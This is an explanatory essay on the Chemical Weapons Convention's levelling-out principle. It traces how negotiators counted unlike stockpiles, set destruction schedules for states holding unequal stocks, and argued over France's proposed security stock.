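# The levelling-out principle in the Chemical Weapons Convention

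## The problem the rule was written to solve

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires every state that holds them to destroy them, normally within ten years. Its rule on the order of destruction sets which weapons a state must destroy, how much, and by when. The negotiators based that rule on what they called the principle of levelling out, under which very unequal stockpiles should come down to roughly equal levels before all of them reach zero, so that no state is disarmed while a rival still has chemical weapons.

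The rule was needed because destroying chemical weapons takes years, and in the 1980s the arsenals differed enormously in size. A government thinking of joining had to consider its position in year three or year seven, as well as at the end of destruction.

A chemical weapon kills or injures through the toxicity of a substance. Large-scale use began on the Western Front in April 1915 and had caused over a million casualties by the end of the First World War, more than 100,000 of them fatal, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a fact sheet from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The US National Defense University recounts that the United States and the Soviet Union built large arsenals of nerve agents during the Cold War. These compounds disrupt the transmission of nerve impulses and are far more lethal than the gases of 1915–18. The Convention defines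 chemical weapons broadly, to include toxic chemicals and their ingredients (unless a state holds them for a permitted purpose, in amounts that fit that purpose), munitions designed to release them, and equipment designed for use directly with those munitions. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that each of these counts separately as a chemical weapon, so a state must declare and destroy even an empty canister if its makers designed it for poison.

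For most of the twentieth century, international law did not ban the possession of chemical weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war, but some 40 states joined it with reservations, many of them keeping the right to retaliate in kind. In effect it banned only first use, and governments kept stockpiles to deter that. The Convention bans even retaliation, as the U.S. government analysis notes, and it binds a party from the day it enters into force for that party, when the party may still have its full stockpile. The weapons a party has yet to destroy therefore have no lawful use. They would matter if the treaty collapsed or if a party cheated or withdrew, and defence ministries worried about those cases.

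In the late 1980s only the American and Soviet governments admitted to holding chemical weapons. Thomas Bernauer, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, put the number of other alleged owners at 10 to 20, many of them in or near the world's crisis spots. His *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), the standard guide to the talks, was written while they were still going on. He warned that most of the allegations came from intelligence services and that nobody had verified them. Iraq had shown that it had the weapons by using them. The French president told the UN General Assembly in September 1988 that France had none, but some experts doubted this. The negotiators were thus drafting a rule for unequal stockpiles without knowing how many stockpiles there were. The stockpiles that states have since declared under the Convention total 72,304 metric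 tonnes, including weapons since destroyed, according to the World Federation of United Nations Associations' *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025).

The ten-year period dates from the end of the 1970s, and the American experience suggests that it was not excessive. In November 1985 Congress set September 1994 as the date by which the army had to destroy its older weapons. In March 1988 the Defense Department reported that it could not finish until 1997 and that the work would cost 2.7 billion dollars. Some outside experts expected it to cost more than 3 billion. The army had also decided against moving all the weapons to one central incinerator and planned to destroy them at eight storage sites in the continental United States and a ninth on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific. The Soviet Union had plans for destruction but lacked the plants to carry them out. The draft treaty ruled out the cheap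 methods (dumping at sea, burial, burning in open pits), so both countries needed purpose-built facilities. The ten-year figure was political as well as technical. Bernauer reports that some delegations thought better technology might allow a shorter period, while others answered that nobody should reopen a basic compromise.

If two states with unequal stockpiles each destroy the same percentage a year over ten years, the smaller one can lose its usable arsenal years before the larger one does. Suppose one state holds 40,000 agent tonnes (metric tons of the toxic chemical itself, without shell or container) and its rival holds 2,000, and each destroys a tenth of its original stock every year. France suggested in 1987 that the smallest militarily significant stockpile was between 1,000 and 2,000 agent tonnes. On the lower figure, the smaller state reaches the threshold after five years, when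 its rival still holds 20,000 agent tonnes. The larger state reaches it only three months before the ten years end. For almost five years, only the larger state has a usable arsenal, although both have kept to the schedule.

### Paragraph 15

The negotiators' answer is in paragraph 15 of Part IV(A) of the Convention's Verification Annex, which the Federation of American Scientists has online as *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The first of the paragraph's three sentences ties the order of destruction to the treaty's other obligations, including on-site inspection. The second lists four considerations that the order "takes into account".

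The list begins with the parties' interest in "undiminished security during the destruction period", meaning that joining the treaty must not leave a state less secure at any point in the process. Governments agreed on the phrase more easily than on its meaning. In Bernauer's account, Washington and Moscow focused on the balance between their own arsenals, while France considered both superpowers and a number of states it suspected of having chemical weapons. Many developing countries, above all in the Middle East, worried about their neighbours, and since they had hardly any protective equipment, they cared at least as much about help if they were attacked. Because a destruction schedule can do little for a state without a stockpile, most delegations expected security during the transition to come from a combination of a balanced order of destruction, inspections good enough to give early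 warning of cheating, and assistance to victims.

The next consideration is "confidence-building in the early part of the destruction stage". A state is more likely to carry out the large cuts of the later years if it has already seen its rivals make small ones. Much of this early reassurance comes before any large-scale destruction. Each party must declare the location and quantity of its weapons within 30 days, and inspectors then check the inventory on site, using seals where necessary to detect any removal of stock.

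The drafters also wanted room for the "gradual acquisition of experience in the course of destroying chemical weapons". In 1989 nobody had much experience of doing this on an industrial scale. The United States had run a small pilot plant in Utah since 1979. Its first full-scale plant, on Johnston Atoll, still faced a 16-month trial, and the army planned to work out its methods there before starting up any other site. An order of destruction that required large tonnages in the first years would have depended on plants that did not exist. This need for time was hard to reconcile with undiminished security. The quickest way to reassure small holders is for large holders to cut deeply and early, but the large holders also have the most to build and learn before they can start.

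The last consideration is "applicability irrespective of the actual composition of the stockpiles" and of the method a state picks for destroying them. One country might hold mustard gas in bulk tanks and another nerve agent in artillery shells, and the same rule had to work for both. That requires a way to count unlike weapons, which is itself a hard problem.

The paragraph closes with the sentence "The order of destruction is based on the principle of levelling out." Neither that paragraph nor those that follow define the principle or specify what is to become level, at what height, or by what date. The later paragraphs set out a timetable, in which the percentages for the most dangerous weapons are the same for every possessor state (every party that has declared chemical weapons). The whole order of destruction takes up about two of the more than 150 pages in the OPCW's official edition,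 *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

### Where the phrase came from

The drafts make the missing definition easier to understand. Delegations negotiated the convention in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva, and from 1984 they worked on a single joint draft known as the rolling text. According to Bernauer, wording that everyone accepted went into the text, disputed wording could go in between square brackets, and reservations went into footnotes. The footnotes are therefore often the best record of what the delegations were arguing about.

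The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (CD/881, 3 February 1989) has two relevant footnotes, both attached to the title of Article I, the basic ban. The report followed a short winter session in which one of the committee's working groups, under Pablo Macedo of Mexico, dealt with security during the destruction period. In one footnote, a single delegation warned of the effects on states' security of the "very large disproportion, during the transitional period, between existing chemical weapons capabilities". In the other, "other delegations" replied that the parties could solve the problem "through their levelling out by a certain time after the entry into force".

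The report does not name the worried delegation, but it was almost certainly France, which had complained for years about the disproportion between stockpiles. In 1987 France proposed letting each party keep or acquire a small arsenal, a "security stock", until the last two years of destruction. It wanted this written into an annex to Article I, the article that carries the footnotes. Most other delegations objected that this would allow new production and spread the weapons further, and France withdrew the proposal in September 1988. The worry about unequal stockpiles remained, and the other delegations offered levelling out instead.

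The term "levelling out" was already in use. According to Bernauer, the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to level out stockpiles by the next-to-last year of the destruction period, provided the parties had equal security, and the principle had been widely supported since 1988. CD/881 is valuable because it puts the complaint and the reply together on one page. Levelling out was a promise to actual or potential owners of small stockpiles about what would happen midway through the destruction process.

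An appendix to the same report contains an early, fuller version of what became paragraph 15. The order of destruction was to rest on "levelling out the stockpiles of chemical weapons of State Parties, while observing" undiminished security, with a note in brackets that the delegations still had to agree on the level. Below this was a table with a row for each year from the second to the tenth and a column for each of three categories of weapon. The rows were empty and marked "TO BE DEVELOPED", though rival schedules for the table were already in circulation.

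The phrase in the final text no longer mentions the stockpiles or the agreed level. The February 1989 draft also applied the order of destruction irrespective of the "composition or size" of stockpiles, whereas the treaty mentions only composition. That change makes sense, since a rule meant to bring unequal stockpiles level can hardly ignore their size. The other omissions are harder to explain. Paragraph 15 alone does not make the meaning of its central term clear, so readers have to rely on the negotiating history, in which the delegations agreed on the aim well before they agreed on a number.

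### From draft to treaty

Eight years separate CD/881 from the treaty's entry into force. The main dates, most of them in SIPRI's fact sheet, are these:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1968 | Talks on chemical and biological weapons begin in Geneva |
| 1984 | Negotiators agree on the structure of the rolling text |
| 1 June 1990 | The United States and the Soviet Union sign a bilateral agreement on destroying, and no longer producing, chemical weapons |
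| September 1992 | The Conference on Disarmament settles the final text |
| 13 January 1993 | The Convention opens for signature in Paris |
| 29 April 1997 | The Convention enters into force |

The ten-year timetable for destruction started on 29 April 1997, which set the final deadline at 29 April 2007. A state that joined late had the same deadline and therefore less time to meet it.

The Convention also created a body to run all this, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague. It has three organs. The Conference of the States Parties is the governing body, and every party belongs to it. The draft of August 1991 already provided for this membership, according to IAI, an Italian institute of international affairs. The Executive Council is a smaller group of member states that handles business between the Conference's sessions. The Technical Secretariat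 is the permanent staff, including the inspectors.

A possessor state first submits a general plan for its whole destruction programme. The Council compares the plan with the order of destruction and, if the two do not match, consults the state to bring the plan into line. At least 60 days before each year of destruction begins, the state sends the Secretariat a detailed plan of what it will destroy, where and when. Inspectors monitor the work at the plants, and within 60 days of the year's end the state reports what it destroyed. If a state expects to miss a deadline, it applies to the Council, which makes a recommendation, and the Conference decides.

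## Counting weapons that are not alike

The draft treaty of 1989 required each possessor state to start destroying its chemical weapons within one year and finish within ten, with at least a ninth of the stockpile destroyed in each of the nine annual periods. To apply this rule, the parties had to agree how to add up different kinds of weapons. A single stockpile could contain nerve agent in rockets, mustard gas in bulk tanks, and unfilled shells. A tonne of nerve agent holds far more lethal doses than a tonne of mustard, which mostly wounds but lingers on the ground and can keep troops out of an area for days. An empty shell adds nothing to a count by weight of agent, although an army with agent in bulk storage could fill it.

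Bernauer calls the comparison of stockpiles an issue "of rather technical nature" and lists possible measures: the total quantity of agent, its toxicity, or some other factor that affects a weapon's military value. He also asks how to compare chemicals that kill with chemicals that only harm.

For a state with a single agent, it makes no difference whether the stockpile is measured by weight or toxicity. A ninth of 900 tonnes of mustard is 100 tonnes, whether inspectors count tonnes or lethal doses. The unit matters when a state holds a mixture, because the state can then choose which weapons to destroy first. It also matters when governments want to know whether two stockpiles have become level. If one country has 500 tonnes of nerve agent left and its neighbour has 500 tonnes of mustard, they are level by weight, but the neighbour would probably still be worried because nerve agent is much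 more toxic.

### Weighting by toxicity

China, Spain and Belgium each proposed to count a weapon's strength as well as its weight. Bernauer summarises all three methods.

The Chinese proposal, in a working paper numbered WP.130, started from the weight of each agent and multiplied it by the agent's "toxicity intensity". China called the product the "stockpile equivalent". For a stockpile of several agents with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and toxicity factors t₁, t₂ and so on, the total is:

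E = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + …

The method then gives the share of E that a state must eliminate in each phase and converts that share back into the actual weight of agent that the destruction plant must process.

The toxicity factor comes from the median lethal dose, the amount that kills half of those exposed. Toxicologists write this as LD50 for a dose that enters the body directly, for example through the skin. For a gas or vapour they use LCt50, the concentration in the air multiplied by the time of exposure. A stronger poison has a smaller lethal dose, so the factor must rise as the dose falls, as the reciprocal of the dose does, for example.

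China had a reason to want the count to include toxicity. Bernauer lists its *Destruction of chemical weapons* (1985) among the papers that favoured destroying the most dangerous weapons first. Counting by weight gives a state no reason to do that, but the stockpile equivalent gives more credit for a tonne of nerve agent than for a tonne of mustard.

Spain's paper, WP.169, set out a similar calculation in "quantities of equivalent risk" and illustrated it with two examples. It used both the median lethal dose and the median incapacitating dose, the amount that puts half of those exposed out of action. The incapacitating dose matters because some chemicals, such as mustard, disable people at doses far below the lethal one. A method that uses both doses would presumably rate mustard higher than one based only on the lethal dose.

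Belgium's *Order of elimination of chemical weapons stocks* (1986), also known as CD/697, took mustard gas as the reference compound. Each lethal agent had an "equivalent weight", meaning the weight of mustard that would match it. If D is the median lethal dose, the natural way to calculate this is:

equivalent weight = actual weight × (D of mustard ÷ D of the agent)

A state would add up the equivalent weights of its lethal agents and divide the total by the number of destruction periods. The result would be its "planned minimum rate", the least it would have to destroy in each period. Belgium avoided comparing lethal chemicals with merely harmful ones by giving the harmful ones a separate total and quota.

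These ideas got as far as the draft treaty. A bracketed passage in the 1989 rolling text required each party to destroy at least a ninth of its stockpile per period "in measure of stockpile equivalent and/or equivalent mustard weight". The "and/or" left open whether the Chinese or the Belgian unit would apply.

### Mongolia's objection

Mongolia argued in WP.162, with good reason, that equivalence factors would be complicated and difficult to apply. An agent's toxicity depends on how it enters the body. Sarin evaporates quickly and kills mainly through the lungs, while VX, a thicker nerve agent, can kill through a drop on the skin, so the ratio of either agent's toxicity to mustard's changes with the route of exposure. An LD50 and an LCt50 are in different units and cannot be added together. Lethal doses for humans are also estimates, largely from animal experiments, and a government could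 always produce a different estimate.

Mongolia proposed to sort the weapons into categories of roughly similar effectiveness and measure them by weight alone within each category. It would group them by the toxicity of the agent and by whether the chemicals were in munitions, in other devices or in bulk, with separate categories for empty munitions and empty devices. It would also separate ready-made agents from binary weapons, in which two components form the agent when mixed. Empty munitions would count as the standard tonnage of chemical they could hold. The parties could correct the classification once they had declared their stocks.

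Every possessor state would then destroy a ninth of each category in each annual period, choosing what to destroy first within a category. Mongolia said that this would settle both how to compare stockpiles and the order of destruction. Nobody would need to know how many tonnes of mustard equal a tonne of nerve agent, because no state could substitute one for the other.

### One stockpile, two counts

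For example, a state might hold 900 tonnes of mustard and 100 tonnes of a hypothetical agent X that is ten times as toxic. In mustard equivalent, agent X counts as 1,000 tonnes and the whole stockpile as 1,900.

| | Plain weight | Mustard equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Whole stockpile | 1,000 tonnes | 1,900 tonnes |
| One-ninth quota | 111.1 tonnes | 211.1 tonnes |
| First quota, destroying mustard first | 111.1 tonnes of mustard | 211.1 tonnes of mustard |
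| First quota, destroying agent X first | All 100 tonnes of X and 11.1 tonnes of mustard | 21.1 tonnes of X |

If the stockpile is measured by plain weight, a state that wants to keep its most dangerous weapons destroys the mustard first. After eight of the nine periods, it has destroyed 889 tonnes and can truthfully report that 11 per cent of its stockpile remains. The remainder consists of all 100 tonnes of agent X and 11 tonnes of mustard. Measured in mustard equivalent, that is 1,011 tonnes, or 53 per cent of the original stockpile.

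Counting in mustard equivalent prevents this, but it lets the state meet its quota with 21 tonnes a year if it destroys agent X first. After four years the state is exactly on schedule, though it has destroyed 84 of its 1,000 tonnes and still has all its mustard. This is fair if agent X is as useful in war as its toxicity suggests, because the state has given up its best weapons first. But if the stock of agent X is old and has decomposed, or the state has no good way to deliver it, the state has received ten tonnes of credit for each tonne of a weapon it had little use for.

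A state would have reason to dispute the factor of ten, and the factor it argued for would depend on which agent it planned to destroy first. If it planned to start with agent X, it would prefer a higher factor. Persuading the others that agent X is 20 times as toxic as mustard would reduce its first quota from 21.1 tonnes of agent X to 16.1. If it planned to start with mustard, it would prefer a lower factor. A factor of five would reduce its first quota from 211.1 tonnes of mustard to 155.6. The conference would have to settle such a factor for every agent in every arsenal.

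Mongolia's approach prevents both manoeuvres, but only if the categories are narrow enough to separate unlike agents, such as agent X and mustard. The state then destroys a ninth of each, which is 11.1 tonnes of agent X and 100 tonnes of mustard. The total is 111.1 tonnes by weight and 211.1 tonnes in mustard equivalent, which meets both quotas exactly. The same holds for any other toxicity factor.

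### The three categories

The Convention's approach is close to Mongolia's but uses fewer categories. In the FAS text, paragraph 16 of Part IV(A) divides chemical weapons into three categories, and the U.S. government analysis explains what falls into each.

Category 1 consists of weapons based on Schedule 1 chemicals, and their parts and components. Schedule 1 lists the chemicals of greatest concern under the Convention, including nerve agents and sulphur mustard. The category covers both filled munitions and agent in bulk containers.

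Category 2 consists of weapons based on any other chemical, such as phosgene, a choking gas from the First World War. The chemical need not be on any of the Convention's lists, as long as the state held it as a weapon.

Category 3 covers unfilled munitions and devices, and equipment designed solely for use with chemical munitions, such as filling apparatus. Ordinary artillery and aircraft do not count, even if they could deliver chemical weapons.

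The categories have separate timetables, and a surplus in one does not make up for a shortfall in another. For Category 2, the comparison factor, or measure of progress, is the weight of the chemicals. According to the American analysis, this means the weight of the agent, regardless of the size, type or number of containers. A state therefore gains no advantage by destroying heavy shells that contain little agent.

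For unfilled munitions and devices the comparison factor is nominal fill volume in cubic metres, where "nominal" means the estimated or theoretical volume, so nobody has to measure each shell. Volume is a better unit than the number of items. Suppose a state has 900 empty shells that hold three litres each and 100 spray tanks that hold 300 litres each. If it had to destroy a tenth of the items, it could destroy 100 shells and lose less than 1 per cent of its capacity. A tenth by volume is 3,270 litres, which would require destroying, for example, 11 tanks, or all the shells and two tanks. Volume is also a better unit than Mongolia's standard tonnage, because the same shell holds different weights of different agents, so a count in tonnes requires an assumption about which agent would have filled it.

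Equipment has no common capacity to measure, so the treaty counts items. A filling machine counts the same as a far less important piece of handling gear. The drafters seem to have accepted this in order to have a unit that anyone can check.

The Convention still uses toxicity, but only to classify chemicals. Within a category, a chemical's toxicity does not affect how much a tonne of it counts. A state that declares a mixture must put it in the category of its most toxic ingredient, so it cannot move nerve agent into Category 2 by blending it with something less toxic. A state that declares an unscheduled chemical must supply the toxicity of the pure compound so that the parties can consider adding it to a schedule. According to the American analysis, a weapon moves to Category 1 if its chemical is later added to Schedule 1.

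### The missing unit for Category 1

Paragraph 17 gives one comparison factor for Category 2 and two for Category 3, but none for Category 1, which contains the most dangerous weapons. A state must destroy given percentages "of the Category 1 chemical weapons", but the text does not specify whether these are percentages of weight, of munitions or of anything else. The U.S. government analysis explains the unit for the other two categories but only repeats the percentages for Category 1.

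Earlier drafts of the Convention specified a unit for comparing weapons. The appendix to CD/881, the Conference on Disarmament's report of February 1989, gave "agent tons" as the comparison factor for both Category 1 and Category 2. CD/1116, the Conference's draft of January 1992, still used "chemical weapon agent tonnes" for Category 1. The final text later that year omitted the phrase.

The omission was probably an accident of redrafting. The provisions for Categories 2 and 3, including their units, went from CD/1116 into the treaty almost word for word, but the negotiators replaced the whole timetable for Category 1, whose last sentence had specified the unit. The need for a unit may also have become less obvious. The 1992 draft limited how many tonnes a state could still have near the end of the period, which makes no sense without a unit. The final text has only percentages, which look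 complete without one even though percentages of a mixed stockpile also require it.

The rest of the annex suggests that weapons are counted by weight. States must declare the aggregate quantity of each chemical, which according to the American analysis excludes the weight of the weapon or container. The rule for binary weapons converts their components into tonnes of agent "for the purposes of the order of destruction", and binary nerve agents are Category 1 weapons. That conversion would serve no purpose if Category 1 weapons were counted by the shell. Weight also appears to be the unit used in practice. WFUNA's worldwide total of declared stockpiles adds the agents by weight, with no adjustment for toxicity. This is indirect evidence, since a published total need not use the same unit as a legal deadline, but nothing in the treaty supports a different unit.

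If Category 1 is measured by weight, the treaty has the same weakness as the invented example. If agent X is a nerve agent, it shares Category 1 with the mustard, and paragraph 17 does not set which one the state must destroy first. At the last intermediate deadline, when 45 per cent must have been destroyed, the state could have destroyed 450 tonnes of mustard and none of its nerve agent. It would then have 55 per cent of its stockpile by weight and 76 per cent in mustard equivalent. The order of destruction also does not adjust for purity. A state must report the purity of bulk chemicals only if it knows the figure, and according to the American analysis it does not have to test them. A tonne of decayed agent therefore seems to count as a full tonne, and a state can destroy its worst stock first.

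A separate category for nerve agents would have closed most of this gap without toxicity factors. It would also have forced states to build plants for nerve agent and for mustard at the same time, when few had experience with either.

### Binary weapons

A binary weapon keeps two components apart until it is on its way to the target, when they mix and react to form the agent. Until then there is no finished agent to weigh. The components may also differ greatly in importance, since one can be a fairly ordinary chemical. Counting only finished agent would have put binary weapons at zero, while adding up both components would have included a lot of material that never becomes poison.

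Paragraph 18 bases the count on the "key component", the one that does most to determine the toxic properties of the final product. The state uses the chemical equation to calculate how much agent its key component could produce if all of it reacted, and counts that amount. In the U.S. government's example, one kilogram of key component forms one and a half kilograms of agent. At that ratio, a state with 200 tonnes of the component has 300 agent tonnes to destroy, and it declares them in the finished agent's category.

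The negotiators took some time to settle on this component. In CD/1116 the words "limiting" and "key" still appeared side by side in square brackets. The limiting component is whichever would run out first, so a count based on it measures how much agent the state could make from the supplies it has declared. A count based on the key component measures how much it could make if it obtained enough of the other one. The second measure is more cautious when the other component is easy to buy.

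Destroying the other component earns the state no credit, but the state must destroy it in step with the key component. In the American analysis's example, a munition takes one litre of key component and two litres of the other, so the state must destroy two litres of the other component with every litre of key component. The treaty sets this ratio by weight. The state must destroy any surplus of the other component within two years of the start of destruction, and at the end of each later year it may keep only enough to match its remaining key component.

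Suppose the state with 200 tonnes of key component also has 500 tonnes of the other component, and its munitions use two tonnes of the other for each tonne of key component. Only 400 tonnes of the other component can be matched, so the state must destroy the surplus 100 tonnes in the first two years. If it then destroys 40 tonnes of key component, it earns credit for 60 agent tonnes and must also destroy 80 tonnes of the other component, for no credit. That leaves 160 tonnes of key component and 320 tonnes of the other, still in the ratio of one to two. Without this requirement, the state could have kept its full stock of the other component for use with any key component it had hidden or might make later.

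The calculation assumes a yield of 100 per cent, which a shell in flight is unlikely to reach. This does not matter for a state with only one type of binary weapon, because the assumption overstates the total and the amount destroyed by the same proportion. A state that also holds ready-made agent gains a little by destroying its binary weapons first, since each tonne counted as destroyed represents less than a tonne of usable agent. To correct for this, the parties would have needed to know how well each other's shells worked, which armies keep secret.

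## Choosing a schedule for unequal stockpiles

Even with a unit for comparing stockpiles, delegations had to decide how much each state should destroy each year. There are three basic ways to share out the reductions. With equal quantities, every state destroys the same tonnage. With equal proportions, every state destroys the same percentage of its declared stockpile. With equal ceilings, no state may have more than a set amount left on a given date, so a state already below the ceiling does not have to destroy anything yet.

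Requiring every state to destroy the same quantity each year favours the largest holder. If three states hold 40,000, 30,000 and 1,000 agent tonnes of the same chemical and have nine annual periods to destroy it all, the largest holder must destroy 4,444 tonnes a year to finish on time. If the other two must destroy the same tonnage, the smallest holder has nothing left after about twelve weeks, and the middle holder runs out after six years and nine months. The largest holder then still has 10,000 tonnes, and is the only one of the three with chemical weapons for the last two years and three months.

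With equal proportions, all three states reach zero on the same day, and until then the largest always has forty times as much as the smallest. This suits the middle holder fairly well. It keeps its thirtyfold lead over the small holder, which it would lose under a common ceiling, and it does not fall further behind the largest, as it would with equal quantities. (If it worried only about the largest holder, it would still prefer a ceiling.)

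Setting the same ceiling for every state favours those with small stockpiles. If the ceiling is 1,000 tonnes, the state with the largest stockpile has to destroy 39,000 tonnes to reach it, the middle one 29,000 and the smallest none.

The draft treaty started from equal proportions, and most of the argument between 1985 and 1989 was about whether to add a ceiling and how early it should apply. Nobody in Geneva seems to have proposed equal quantities.

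### One ninth a year

The draft treaty's minimum of one ninth a year is a rule of equal proportions. It was practical because a state could work out its quota from its own declaration, without knowing what anyone else held, and could build its destruction plants for a steady load.

Belgium's paper of May 1986 also proposed proportional cuts and did not mention levelling out. But Bernauer notes that Belgium recognised that states with small stockpiles might need permission to postpone all destruction until the final phase, because proportional cuts would soon leave them without usable arsenals.

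France made this complaint most often. Bernauer summarises it as a fear that small holders would have no chemical weapons left after a short time, but that would happen only if all states destroyed equal quantities. If each state destroys a ninth of its stockpile every year, a small holder has some weapons until the last day, though it soon has too few to matter.

Bernauer writes that destroying a ninth a year would lead to "levelling out at a relatively late stage", and that France and a few others criticised the rule for that reason. A Mongolian paper of January 1988 applied the ninth within each category of weapon, and Bernauer writes that this would similarly leave all states with approximately equal quantities after eight or nine years.

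The arithmetic does not support this. After eight of the nine periods, the three invented states have 4,444, 3,333 and 111 tonnes. The largest still has forty times as much as the smallest, exactly as it did on the first day. In general, a state that starts with S tonnes has this much left after k periods:

S × (1 − k/9)

The factor in brackets is the same for every state, so the ratio between any two stockpiles stays constant until both reach zero.

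Bernauer may have meant only that the gap in tonnes between the largest and smallest stockpiles shrinks. It does, from 39,000 to 4,333, but any schedule that takes everyone to zero eventually closes the gap. Another possibility is that the last ninth would be too small for the inequality to matter, but that is true only for states that start with modest stockpiles. If an army needs 1,000 tonnes for a useful arsenal, the last ninth is too small only if the state started with less than 9,000 tonnes. The two large holders in the example started with well over that.

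Bernauer most likely conflated two parts of one proposal. The working paper he was summarising also provided for the table, still empty in 1989, that was to set "maximum allowed quantities" for each year. A common maximum would have levelled the stockpiles, but only by requiring states to destroy unequal percentages. For the three invented states to reach 1,000 tonnes each, the largest would have to destroy 97.5 per cent of its stockpile, the middle one 96.7 per cent and the smallest nothing.

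### A common ceiling in year eight or nine

A late ceiling had the widest support. In 1987, the Soviet Union accepted levelling out by the next-to-last year on condition of equal security, in particular for the members of NATO and the Warsaw Treaty, the Soviet-led alliance. In bilateral talks in 1989, the Soviet Union and the United States moved towards the eighth year instead.

Under a late ceiling, the large holders have to destroy only a little more each year than under annual ninths. Suppose destruction starts after one year and every state must be down to 1,000 tonnes by the end of year nine. The largest state then has eight years to destroy 39,000 tonnes, or 4,875 tonnes a year, compared with 4,444 under the ninths. If the ceiling applies a year earlier, the figure rises to 5,571. The small holder does not have to destroy anything until the ceiling starts to fall towards zero.

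France thought the ninth year was too late. With a ceiling in that year, the largest state in the example still has 5,875 tonnes at the end of year eight. The Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Four Hundred and Forty-Ninth Plenary Meeting* (1988) records that in March 1988 the French ambassador in Geneva, Pierre Morel, called levelling out "an interesting element" but objected that it applied only to the end of the period and solved only part of the problem. He asked how it would deal with countries that joined the treaty only in the eighth year.

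Under the draft treaty at the time, each state's ten years to destroy its stockpile began when the treaty entered into force for that state, which gave latecomers an advantage. Suppose a country with 5,000 tonnes joins at the end of year eight, when everyone else is down to 1,000. It waits a year and then destroys a ninth of its stockpile annually. Eight years after joining, it still has more than 1,000 tonnes, while the earlier parties have had none for six years. The Convention later removed this advantage by holding latecomers to the same final date as everyone else.

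### The most dangerous weapons first

China wanted states to destroy their most dangerous weapons first. According to Bernauer, France, Mexico and Argentina also supported this idea at various times. States would start with nerve agents, and perhaps binary weapons, and leave the merely harmful chemicals until last. The idea appealed because it would eliminate the most feared weapons in the early years, when trust would be lowest.

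Destroying the most lethal agents first does not by itself solve the problem of unequal stockpiles. Suppose the small holder's 1,000 tonnes are all nerve agent, while the largest holder has 20,000 tonnes each of nerve agent and mustard. If every state has to destroy its nerve agent in the first five years, the small holder then has no chemical weapons left, while the largest still has 20,000 tonnes of mustard. The idea also meant that new plants with inexperienced crews would start on the most lethal material.

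Bernauer reports that the delegations saw the need to combine this approach with proportional cuts in phases, so that nobody's security suffered. The approach survived in roughly that form, in the methods that gave extra credit for toxic agents and in the division of weapons into categories. But the working paper gave states until year ten to destroy the more dangerous weapons in Category 1, while they had to finish with Categories 2 and 3 by year five.

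### The French plan of 1985

Unlike the other schedules, the one in France's 1985 working paper *Chemical weapons* (CD/630) divided destruction into a preparation phase and three stages, and no stage could begin until every country concerned had completed the one before. The main holders would reach parity by the end of year five. The countries destroying munitions could then keep a militarily significant stockpile until year eight and would destroy it in the last two years.

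With fixed dates, a state that keeps its promises goes on disarming even if a rival falls behind. Under the French rule, that state would finish its current stage and wait. For example, if the middle holder's plant broke down during the second stage, the largest holder would complete its own second stage and stop, so it could never be more than one stage ahead.

The plan was safer for each state at each step, but less likely to reach zero on time because the slowest state set the pace for everyone. A single breakdown could hold up the whole programme and make the ten-year limit impossible to meet. A government that regretted joining could also delay the programme by being slow, without openly breaking the treaty.

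Morel complained in 1987 that after two years the Conference had still not discussed the question in detail. By then France had expanded one part of the plan, the stockpile that states could keep until year eight, into a separate proposal that was hard to ignore.

### The French security stock

France's *Working paper on the maintenance of security balance among all the parties* (1987), better known as CD/757, offered every party the option of this small arsenal, the "security stock". Morel's long speech introducing the paper on 16 June 1987 is in the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Four Hundred and Thirteenth Plenary Meeting* (1987).

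He began by saying that ten years "is a very long period for the security of a State". Governments would have to join before they knew what weapons the others had, because declarations were not due until 30 days after the treaty entered into force. He argued that under every schedule then being discussed, small stockpiles would become insignificant in the first years, and a few states would hold nearly all the remaining weapons until the end of the period. If a technical failure or a political crisis then interrupted destruction, one or two states would be able to cope and the rest would be unprepared. He warned that the convention could become, like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a treaty for disarming countries that were already disarmed.

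Morel mainly had the Soviet Union in mind, though he referred only to "a single European State" with considerable resources. He put the arsenals of the major powers at tens of thousands of tons on one side and hundreds of thousands on the other. The higher figure is more than all governments have since declared in total, unless he was counting the weight of the munitions as well as the agent. Even a Soviet stockpile of 40,000 tonnes would have been many times larger than anything France could have built, so France's case did not depend on the higher figure.

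Under the terms set out in the speech, the stock would be optional, and every state that wanted one would have the same amount, between 1,000 and 2,000 tonnes. It would consist entirely of munitions filled with V-agents, the group of nerve agents that includes VX. Using one type of weapon would make inspection easier and simplify the protection programmes that states needed to maintain.

Bernauer treats this range as the smallest militarily significant stock, but Morel's speech suggests a lower minimum. Morel wanted the stock to be at least twice the smallest useful amount so that it would remain credible until the last year, presumably because half of it would be destroyed in year nine. In that case, the smallest useful amount was at most 500 to 1,000 tonnes.

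A state could divide its stock among up to five sites. France was willing to discuss declaring the sites openly but preferred to keep their locations secret, since an enemy that knew them might destroy the weapons in a surprise attack. The state would record the locations in a sealed envelope. Inspectors would open it only for a challenge inspection, which another party could demand if it suspected a violation. The state could move the weapons as long as it recorded the new location in the same way.

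Each state with a security stock could also run one production plant, under permanent international control, to replace defective munitions and make up for storage accidents. Morel thought the plant would help deter cheating and would convince countries outside the treaty that they had little to gain by staying out. All other chemical weapons would be destroyed on the general timetable, by the end of year eight. The parties would then open the envelopes, place the security stocks under international control and destroy them together, in phases, during years nine and ten. The states would close the plants in year nine and destroy them before the end of year ten.

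Pakistan's ambassador, Mansur Ahmad, responded at the same meeting that his delegation was dismayed, and that secret stockpiles would negate the main objectives of the ban and deepen suspicion among the parties. Most other delegations were also opposed. According to Bernauer, their main argument was that the treaty would legalise a build-up of chemical arsenals and so spread the weapons further. The draft had long banned all production from the day the treaty entered into force, and France wanted an exception for any state that asked for one. If 20 states without chemical weapons had each built the maximum of 2,000 tonnes, they would have added 40,000 tonnes of nerve agent to the world's arsenals.

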